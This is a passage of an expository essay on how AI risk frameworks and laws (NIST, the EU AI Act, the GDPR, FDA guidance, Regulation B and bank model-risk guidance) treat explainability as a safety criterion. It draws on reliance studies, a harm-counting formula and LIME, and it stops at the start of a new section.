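# Explainability as a safety criterion in AI risk assessment

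## How an explanation is supposed to reduce harm

An AI system is explainable if its outputs can come with explanations, meaning information intended to show why the system produced each output. Many AI risk assessment schemes count explainability in a system's favour, on the premise that a person who can see the reason for an output is better able to notice when it is wrong and stop it before it hurts anyone.

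A hospital might use an AI tool to find acute bleeding on CT scans of the head. For each scan, the tool gives a probability of haemorrhage and highlights the suspect regions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tool to illustrate its framework for human oversight. Suppose the tool gives one patient's scan a high probability and highlights a patch near the middle of the brain. The radiologist looks there, sees a harmless calcium deposit and rejects the output, which spares the patient an unnecessary intervention. In this example the radiologist is the reviewer, a person who sees an AI output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect.

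An explanation can easily fail to prevent harm. The tool may highlight a region that had almost nothing to do with the score. The radiologist may see a bleed there because the tool highlighted it, or may recognise that it is calcium only after treatment has begun. A missed bleed is even harder to catch, because the tool highlights nothing and the radiologist sees only an unmarked scan and a low score.

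### Kinds of explanation

The coloured patch is a saliency map, which is a feature attribution for images, drawn as a heatmap over the picture. A feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output, and outside images it is usually a list of numbers. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the list might give most of the weight to the applicant's existing debt, some to a short employment record and almost none to income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats attribution as one narrow problem within the much wider field of explanation.

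*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) defines a counterfactual as the smallest change to the input that would flip the output. For the loan, it might be that the model would have approved the application if the applicant had 4,000 euros less debt. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that most attribution methods measure associations. Without further assumptions, they do not show how the prediction would change if the debt did.

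Other explanations work by comparison. The loan officer sees the files of earlier applicants who resemble this one, perhaps the most similar applicant the model approved alongside the most similar one it refused. Another kind of explanation is a written rationale, a few sentences in ordinary language justifying the output. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) lists such justifications as a separate category. They are the easiest kind to read, which is an advantage but also creates a difficulty discussed below.

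Some models, called inherently interpretable models, are simple enough for their own workings to serve as the explanation. For example, a bank could add two points for each missed payment and three for debts above half of income, and refuse the loan at five points. Anyone with the rule and the applicant's file can work out the decision on paper. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) counts linear regression, decision trees and rule-based learners as inherently interpretable. It adds that most research goes into post-hoc explanations because opaque models often perform better. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step after the model has given its output, so it can be wrong about how the model works. The points rule avoids this error because the rule itself is the explanation, but it may still turn away people who would have repaid.

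### The steps in between

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an explanation does not improve safety merely by making people feel informed or trust the system more. These effects can serve at most as safety proxies, properties that an assessor checks in place of safety because safety itself is hard to measure.

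For an explanation to lower risk through a reviewer, it must first be faithful. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. If the highlighted patch did not drive the haemorrhage score, the radiologist is examining the wrong place. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. A highlight over something that looks like blood is plausible even if the model responded to something else. A faithful highlight over the edge of the scan would look absurd, but the radiologist would learn from it that the score depended on that region.

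The reviewer must then read and understand the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out. Each participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation, although the researchers had assumed people would read it. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the incorrect option inside one explanation, and 87% of participants shown that explanation did not follow the instruction. That figure overstates the neglect, because the instruction appeared in the easiest task, where everyone had already chosen correctly and the AI agreed. Participants spent only about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own first choice, so an error shared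 by the reviewer and the model is likely to get the least scrutiny.

A person can understand a model without being able to recognise its mistakes. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things a person might grasp: the true answer, the answer the model will give, and the cases where these differ. Most explanations derive from the model, so they can help a person predict its answers but cannot by themselves reveal where it errs. A loan officer who learns that the model relies heavily on employment history understands the model better, but this does not help the officer judge whether an applicant will repay unless the officer also knows something about how employment relates to repayment. Chen and colleagues prove this within a formal framework, and their experiments are consistent with the theorem but do not test it directly. Participants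 agreed with the model more often when the researchers removed the cues that let them use their own knowledge. They also agreed more when an explanation matched their intuitions, which helps only as far as those intuitions are sound.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to value an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a decision, and proves that the improvement is zero for an ideal reasoner. This is because the method computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, so the explanation adds no information about the case beyond what those two contain. If an explanation highlights a calcium deposit in a scan, for example, the deposit was already in the scan, and the highlight can help only because radiologists are busy and fallible and do not extract everything from a scan. Explanations can still be useful,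 since all reviewers have such limits, but the benefit depends on the limits of the particular people using them, and no one can establish it by inspecting the explanation alone.

Last, someone must correct the error in time. According to Gaube and colleagues, that person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be available and workable in the circumstances. A junior doctor who is not allowed to overrule the tool lacks the authority. A radiologist who opens the scan after the surgeon has begun no longer has a workable way to correct the error, however good the explanation was.

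The success rates of the four steps multiply. If each step succeeded for a hypothetical 80% of the wrong outputs that reached it, the explanation would lead to a timely correction in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of cases. This figure overstates the explanation's benefit, because the reviewer would have caught some of those errors without it.

Explanations can also improve results without passing through these steps. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Compared with showing no explanation, highlighting the words an attribution method picked out raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words, which do not reflect the model's reasons, raised it by about 7 points, and the uncertainty ranges of the two figures overlap. So better decisions with explanations do not show that people understood the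 model's reasons and used them to find its errors.

### Repair, audit and challenge

Besides helping the reviewer at the screen, an explanation may help developers find a fault and repair the model before release. If attributions for the bleeding detector keep highlighting a text label that one scanner prints in the corner of its images, an engineer can remove the label and retrain the model, which benefits every later patient. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor and can be audited more thoroughly.

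Auditors examine the system from outside and, according to Chen and colleagues, want to know whether the model's behaviour and errors comply with the law. They usually look for patterns across many cases. People doing what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight also look for such patterns, monitoring a deployed system over weeks, and they may retrain or redesign it. Neither group needs to catch a particular wrong output before it takes effect. They have more time than a radiologist on a night shift and a better chance of noticing a fault that is invisible in any single case.

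The person affected can also use an explanation to challenge the decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* to give people the reasons behind an AI-assisted decision so that they can judge whether the reasoning is flawed and, if they wish, build a coherent case against it. An applicant refused by a bank has a reason to read the explanation closely and knows facts that the bank may not, such as that the debt on file belongs to a former spouse. But because the challenge comes after the refusal, it can only shorten the harm or undo part of it, and it doesn't help applicants who never complain.

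### What reviewers accept

When an explanation is meant to reduce harm by helping a human reviewer, its effect depends on which AI outputs the reviewer accepts. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, ties appropriate reliance to people's ability to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference.

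Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence. It is one cause of overreliance, but a reviewer can also over-rely without it, by accepting a wrong output when they have no contrary evidence. The ICO uses the term more loosely, for any overreliance on AI outputs, and uses "automation-distrust bias" for relying on them too little. Neither tendency is universal. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) identifies overreliance as a reason why overseers miss erroneous and unfair outputs, but also cites operators who caught a system's errors.

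*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) counts reliance only in cases where the human and the AI would have answered differently, since a reviewer who would have made the same mistake alone has not relied on the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) objects to judging reliance by its outcome. It proposes that reliance is appropriate when the reviewer defers to an AI that can be expected to do better than the reviewer would, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case. This is a fair way to judge a reviewer, but a risk assessment has to count the outcome, because the patient bears the consequences of an accepted error even when accepting it was reasonable.

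In a study by Spillner and colleagues, participants fell far short of the ideal of switching to the AI's answer only when it was right. When the AI disagreed with their first choice, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Among participants with no experience of AI who saw the explanation as written text, the rates were 76.7% and 73.3%. The text persuaded these participants but barely helped them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

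### Counting the harm

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort every reviewed output into one of four outcomes. The reviewer accepts a right output, rejects a wrong one, accepts a wrong one or rejects a right one. Only the last two do harm, and they seldom do the same amount. Attaching a cost to each gives a simple formula for the total:

H = N[p·a_w·c_a + (1 − p)·(1 − a_r)·c_r]

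N is the number of outputs, and p is the share of them that are wrong. The reviewer accepts a share a_w of the wrong outputs and a share a_r of the right ones. An accepted error causes harm c_a on average, and a rejected correct output causes harm c_r. The formula assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output then decides correctly. This is true when there are only two options, but optimistic when there are more.

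In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. Without explanations, reviewers accept 60% of the wrong outputs and 80% of the right ones. With explanations, they accept 70% and 90%.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 40 | 30 |
| Right outputs accepted | 720 | 810 |
| Right outputs rejected | 180 | 90 |
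| Correct final decisions | 760 (76%) | 840 (84%) |

Accuracy rises by eight percentage points, so the explanations would look successful in a study that measured only accuracy. But while reviewers reject 90 fewer correct outputs, they also accept ten more errors. If c_a is the harm from an accepted error and c_r is the harm from a rejected correct output, total harm changes by 10·c_a − 90·c_r, so it rises if c_a is more than nine times c_r.

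Whether nine is a high threshold depends on the use. If the hospital's tool clears scans as normal, accepting an error may send a bleeding patient home, while rejecting a correct output means a colleague spends ten minutes on a second reading. The first harm is far more than nine times the second. When the tool correctly reports a bleed, rejecting the output is the dangerous mistake, so an assessor would have to apply the formula separately to the two kinds of output. The threshold also depends on the model's error rate, p. Where explanations raise both acceptance rates by the same amount, as here, the threshold is (1 − p)/p, which is 9 when one output in ten is wrong and 99 when one in a hundred is.

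Accuracy rises in the example because reviewers accept more outputs, both right and wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when reviewers cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones and the model is right more often than not, expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of outputs they accept. It peaks when they accept every output, so judging such reviewers by accuracy alone favors those who don't review at all. In the example, accepting everything would give 90% accuracy, higher than either column of the table, but would let all 100 errors through.

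One remedy they suggest is a score called F0.5, which counts accepting wrong outputs as worse than rejecting right ones. The correction is mild, and on the table's numbers the score still rises from about 0.90 without explanations to 0.92 with them. A fixed weighting cannot replace an estimate of how much harm each kind of error would do in a particular case.

Real reviewers can behave much like the invented ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right in exactly 75% of cases. Some participants also saw a short written rationale. The rationales raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and made participants' decisions more accurate. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference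 that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that in every 1,000 judgements, people shown rationales would reject right advice about 35 fewer times and accept wrong advice about 6 more times. The rationales would then increase total harm if accepting wrong advice did more than about six times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

In the same experiment, some participants saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical data beside its overall advice. Acceptance of right advice rose by about five points, and rejection of wrong advice fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, this time by more than chance would readily explain. The extra information would therefore do net harm if accepting an error were more than about two and a half times as harmful as rejecting a correct output. With or without any of these aids, participants were right less than 75%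 of the time, the rate they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

Explanations reduce harm if they lead people to accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, no matter how serious each kind of error is. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found less overreliance and higher accuracy with explanations when the task was hard, but no detectable reduction in overreliance when it was easy or of medium difficulty.

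## How risk frameworks and laws use explainability as a sign of safety

Official assessments of AI use explainability in four main ways. A risk framework may list it among the qualities of a trustworthy system, and a product law may require it so that people can oversee the system. In American medicine, it helps determine whether software needs regulatory review. In lending, a company must give reasons to applicants it rejects. Each use assumes a different way for explanations to reduce harm, and the uses differ in how much evidence they require.

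Regulators have good reason to worry about opaque systems, which are hard to check. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but says it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is, particularly as systems change over time. Suppose the hospital's bleeding detector begins to miss bleeds after the hospital buys a new scanner. Good records would reveal the problem, but an engineer who can see what the model responds to is more likely to find the cause. NIST also ties transparency to redress, since people harmed by a wrong output often need information about the system before they can seek a remedy.

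This is a strong argument for being able to inspect a system, but it does not follow that an inspectable system is safer before anyone has inspected it. An assessor who gives a system credit only for providing explanations is treating the chance to inspect it as a good inspection result.

### An item on NIST's list

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST says a revision is in progress, but the 2023 version is still the one available. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which bears directly on explainability.

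The NIST framework lists "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" separately among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its definition of safety, taken from an international standard, is that a system should not endanger human life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. NIST recommends safety measures such as simulation, testing in the field of use, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut a system down. It also lists "explanations" among the things that improve safe operation, but these are explanations of the system's risks, based on evidence from past incidents, rather than reasons for individual outputs.

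NIST also divides what most writers call explainability into two concepts. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as what an output means given the system's purpose. Giving a loan officer the reason a model refused an applicant would come under interpretability. A vendor could therefore document the mechanism and call its system explainable in NIST's sense without ever giving a reviewer the reason for a particular output.

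NIST links explainability and interpretability to risk through what it calls an "underlying assumption", that people perceive a system as risky because they cannot interpret its output or put it in context. This assumption concerns perceived risk, and an explanation can remove a radiologist's distrust of the bleeding detector without helping the radiologist catch more errors. If the distrust was justified, removing it makes matters worse. NIST's assumption covers understanding the output, but preventing harm also requires recognizing errors and acting on them.

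NIST offers no evidence for the assumption and, in its discussion of explainability, asks organisations for none. It advises them to describe how the system functions in terms suited to the user's role, knowledge and skill, and to communicate why the system made a particular prediction. It is far more demanding about accuracy. It says accuracy measurements should always come with realistic test sets and details of the test method, and should take account of false positives, false negatives and "human-AI teaming", meaning how people and the system perform together. An organisation could measure this joint performance with and without explanations to find out whether the explanations help.

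NIST warns against treating the listed characteristics as interchangeable. It makes validity and reliability the base for the others, notes that organisations may have to trade predictive accuracy for interpretability, and considers both accurate but opaque systems and inaccurate but transparent ones undesirable. A procurement team that scored each characteristic out of ten and added up the scores would be ignoring this advice, but it could still describe the result as based on the framework, because NIST leaves metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

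### A support for human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act makes explainability a legal duty for high-risk systems, meaning those with a use listed in its Annex III and those in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 13 requires the companies that develop these systems (providers) to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them (deployers) to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, "where applicable", its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Because of that qualifier, a provider can arguably comply by documenting the system thoroughly, without explaining individual outputs.

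Under Article 14, the transparency serves human oversight, which has to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must therefore design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly (with whatever interpretation tools are available), disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on outputs automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. This meaning is close to the ICO's loose use of the term.

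Articles 13 and 14 follow the steps from explanation to prevented harm more closely than NIST does. They provide for understanding a system, recognising a fault and acting on it, and Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Yet nearly everything in Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, not what they actually do. Radiologists who know about automation bias but still accept nine out of ten wrong outputs would fit its description of overseers. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and a conscientious provider could include overseers in those tests, but neither Article 13 nor Article 14 prescribes any measure of how many errors overseers must catch. Article 14 comes closest to regulating overseers' conduct in its rule on remote biometric identification,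 which requires, with some exceptions, that two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Technical standards may eventually fill this gap, but they are late. Their delay was one of the main reasons that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, a legal news outlet, credit assessment is in the first group and medical devices are in the second. The bank's loan model would therefore come under Articles 13 and 14 eight months before the hospital's bleeding detector.

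Many systems will be exempt for longer. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and the European Union specifies that later units of the same type and model are also covered by this grace period. A detector first sold in July 2028 could therefore be sold unchanged for years without complying. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people equally well. In those cases, particular duties in Articles 9 to 15, which include the articles on transparency and oversight, need not apply in full.

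A smaller amendment loosens the Act's requirement on "AI literacy". Providers and deployers originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Act still requires the appointment of competent overseers for high-risk systems, so the change will matter most for the many other systems, whose reviewers may have little idea how to read a feature attribution chart.

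The recitals to the 2026 regulation, which set out its reasoning, list "a lack of transparency" among the risks inherent to AI systems, alongside bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. This is a stronger position than NIST's. If opacity is a risk in itself, then an explanation lowers risk by definition, even without evidence that it led a reviewer to reject a wrong output. But when the detector misses a patient's bleed, a readable explanation of the score does not help the patient. Opacity belongs in a risk assessment because it hides other faults, so removing it helps only if someone then finds them.

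### The right to an explanation

The Act provides for the people affected by a decision as well as for those overseeing the system. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system in most Annex III categories, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant this right.

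The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, which still applies from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. But it did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. It is therefore doubtful whether an applicant can use Article 86 before December 2027, since no applicable rule would yet classify the system as high-risk.

People subject to fully automated decisions have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The Court of Justice of the European Union greatly clarified its scope in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, found her insufficiently creditworthy. When CK asked how the assessment worked, the company told her that it had given certain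 socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score and other information it sent her indicated very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

An expert appointed by the Viennese court listed what CK would need to check the company's account: the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, someone could have recalculated her score and compared it with other people's scores.

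The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different course, holding that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data and that the company had to account for the gap between the two results. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not call it that. It required an explanation because people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision in order to express their view of it and contest it.

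The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful, but the Court did not say how CK would know whether the company had met this requirement. An explanation short enough for her to follow helps her argue her case but gives her little means of testing whether it is true. The expert's list would have allowed such a test, though few applicants could carry it out themselves. The Court's treatment of trade secrets partly addresses this problem. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An official who has the formula could also check the explanation against it, although the Court did not make that a general requirement.

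CK's case supports the regulators' argument. The company's account was useful to her because it was inconsistent with the refusal, and without a duty to explain, she would have had no account to compare with the refusal. But the case also shows how slow this route can be. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the company owed her more information, and she was still trying to enforce that decision when the European judgment came in February 2025.

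### An exemption for software that clinicians can check

American medical law gives explainability a more powerful role. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of that definition, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exclusion. A software function has to meet four criteria:

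1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or other measuring devices.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, the intention being that the professional will not rely primarily on them.

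The hospital's bleeding detector fails because it analyses images, and explaining its output would not change that. A program that compares a patient's recorded allergies, kidney function and diagnosis with a prescribing guideline, and then suggests a drug, might well pass. If it does, its maker needs no clearance from the FDA and does not have to show the agency that the suggestions are any good. The maker usually decides for itself whether the program passes.

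The exemption is defensible because doctors have always consulted textbooks and guidelines that no device regulator approved, and a program that applies a guideline and cites the passage gives them the same information faster. The doctor can look up the passage and see whether it fits the patient. The comparison is weaker for a model trained on a million patient records. Such a model may list the factors that counted most, but the doctor has no passage to look up and no ready way to tell whether those factors were weighted correctly. The law makes independent review a condition of the exemption in both cases, but the condition is much easier to meet when the program cites a guideline.

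The FDA's guidance recommends that the software or its labelling explain the algorithm's logic to clinicians in plain language, describe the data behind it, report the results of validation studies, and flag missing or unexpected patient data. Only some of this explains why the software produced a particular output. A doctor can learn from validation results how often the program is wrong, and a notice that a kidney test is missing gives a specific reason to doubt the output. Either could do more to prevent a bad prescription than a persuasive list of the factors behind the output.

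In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position. Its 2022 guidance had discussed automation bias under the third criterion, which covers recommendations. The agency reasoned that clinicians are more inclined to accept a single specific answer than a list of options, and that they have less chance to reflect when a decision is urgent. Software that gave a single answer or supported urgent decisions therefore tended to count as a device, whatever reasons it displayed. The 2026 guidance moves automation bias to the fourth criterion, as a factor in whether clinicians can review the basis of the advice. The FDA also said that it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers only one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

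Explanations therefore matter more than they did. Previously, concern about automation bias limited which products could qualify, even if they explained their recommendations well. Now the safeguard against automation bias is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. This assumes that clinicians who can see this basis will notice when the recommendation is wrong. A trial with deliberately biased diagnostic models, described below, casts doubt on that assumption.

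The law doesn't require evidence on this point. Its fourth criterion depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends, so a program can qualify even if most of the doctors using it never open the explanation. As a safeguard, Congress allowed the FDA to bring a software function back under regulation if it finds that the function's use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. One factor the FDA must consider is whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice. However, the FDA uses this power after a product is on sale, and must first make a formal finding. The absence of a test matters most here because an explanation can replace the main check, whereas regulators elsewhere ask for explanations in addition to other checks.

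### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders were giving applicants reasons for denials long before machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that turns down an application to give the applicant an adverse-action notice, generally within 30 days. The notice must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains what counts as a reason in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*.

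The commentary requires that reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the notice must mention it, even if its connection to repaying a loan may be unclear. Where a lender uses both a scoring system and a human assessment, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

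The commentary doesn't require a lender to describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An American applicant might therefore receive only a list of topics, whereas CK could expect to learn how a change in her data would have altered the result. The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

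Even an accurate list of reasons depends on the method used to select them. For scoring systems, the CFPB describes two acceptable methods and permits others that give substantially similar results. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average, but one uses the average for applicants who only just passed and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two methods can therefore select different reasons for the same applicant.

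| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 30 | 10 | 32 | 12 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 14 | 4 | 25 | 15 |

If a lender reports an applicant's two largest shortfalls, the reasons it gives depend on whom it compares the applicant with. It would cite payment history and existing debt in a comparison with applicants who just passed, but length of employment and payment history in a comparison with all applicants. The applicant might decide to pay off a loan after reading the first letter, or to stay in their job after reading the second. Neither letter misstates the score, and the lender is allowed to send either. The calculation also requires each factor to have its own points, as in a scorecard. If the factors interact,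 as they can in a machine-learning model, there may be no separate points to compare, and the lender needs another technique to produce reasons.

The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the bureau's sample forms if those reasons were inaccurate or unspecific. The CFPB withdrew both circulars from 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said that it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It added that the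 withdrawal was not necessarily final.

The duty to give accurate and specific reasons still applies because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, not from the circulars. But lenders no longer have an explicit warning about AI, or a federal regulator likely to act on it. State authorities and other federal agencies keep their own powers.

For a credit notice to help an applicant challenge a decision, the stated reason must be true, and the applicant must understand it, recognise a mistake or an injustice in it, and persuade the lender to reconsider. Regulation B covers only the beginning of this process, though more precisely than NIST or the FDA does. It does not require anyone to check whether the notices lead applicants to correct more errors. The duty to give reasons may also work when applicants do nothing, because a lender may hesitate to use a reason it would be embarrassed to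 put in writing.

The bureau's 2023 circular also described the notice as "a tool to prevent and identify discrimination", according to the law firm BH Law PLLC. But the law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that the CFPB now takes the position that the Act does not authorise claims of disparate impact, which challenge a practice that is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. An applicant who reads "length of residence" in a notice and suspects that the factor screens out recent immigrants still has an accurate explanation, but the regulation no longer supports a disparate impact claim, the most natural complaint to base on it.

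### How banks check their own models

The staff who test a bank's models see much more than an applicant does, and American bank regulators give explanation a smaller role in that testing. A 2011 guidance on model risk, the harm a bank suffers from decisions based on faulty or misused models, was the standard reference until the regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models.

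The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions "interpretability measures" once. It lists them and comparison with other models as ways to judge whether a model's design is sound when evaluating the theory behind it is impractical. The guidance then describes outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. For example, a loan model may have a reasonable explanation for predicting few defaults among borrowers with short employment records, and outcomes analysis will show whether those borrowers defaulted. Large or persistent deviations may call for adjusting or rebuilding the model.

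The Federal Reserve also describes who should do the checking. "Effective challenge", its term for critical review, needs experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to bring about change. Like Article 14 of the AI Act, this reflects the idea that understanding a model achieves little if the person who understands it cannot act. Unlike Article 14, the guidance also includes a method for finding out whether the model was wrong. Its main gap is that it does not measure harm to customers, because it defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and wrongly refusing an applicant may cost the bank very little.

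The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators state that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, although they may still act on legal violations or unsafe practices. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with over 30 billion dollars in assets. They excluded generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they consider both new and changing quickly. The OCC announced in the same bulletin that the agencies would soon ask for information on how banks use such systems. The guidance therefore contains no specific advice on how to validate the reasons a language model writes in a bank's refusal letters, though Regulation B still requires each reason to be accurate.

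## Whether a post-hoc explanation matches what the model did

Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons, and the Court of Justice expects an account of the procedure actually applied. A bank that uses a points rule can take both directly from the rule. A bank that uses a neural network usually needs a post-hoc explanation, and LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods for producing one. Each computes a precisely defined quantity, but people often interpret it as answering a different question.

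### Fitting a simple model around one case

Suppose a loan model uses only income and postcode to estimate the risk of default on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score is 0.5. One applicant's low income would give 0.7 with a typical postcode, and her postcode would give 0.6 with a typical income. Together they give 0.9, and the bank refuses her the loan.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It would explain the 0.9 as follows:

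1. LIME describes the case as a set of features that are either on or off. Here "on" means the applicant's own value and "off" a typical one. In a text the features are words, and in a scan they are patches of the image, which LIME greys out to switch them off.
2. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of features switched off.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
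4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a simple sum, with one coefficient for each of a few features, to the recorded scores. The coefficients are the explanation.

LIME fits a simple model g by minimising Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]², where f is the original model, each z is an altered copy of the input, and π(z) is the weight of that copy. A cap on the number of features keeps g readable.

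The loan example allows only four versions of the applicant. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum starts at 0.475 and adds 0.25 for her low income and 0.15 for her postcode. It misses each score by 0.025. If each feature switched off cuts a version's weight to a quarter, the coefficients become 0.28 and 0.18. The fit is then almost exact for the applicant (0.896 against 0.9) but worse for the typical applicant (0.436 against 0.5). Neither pair of coefficients is the true one, because the model has no single coefficient for income. A low income adds 0.2 to the risk in a typical postcode and 0.3 in hers.

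Ribeiro and colleagues write that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The choice of features can also rule one out. For instance, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches can explain why. LIME's results also depend partly on chance, because it uses randomly altered copies of the case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty in the results, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to it.

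### Dividing the credit

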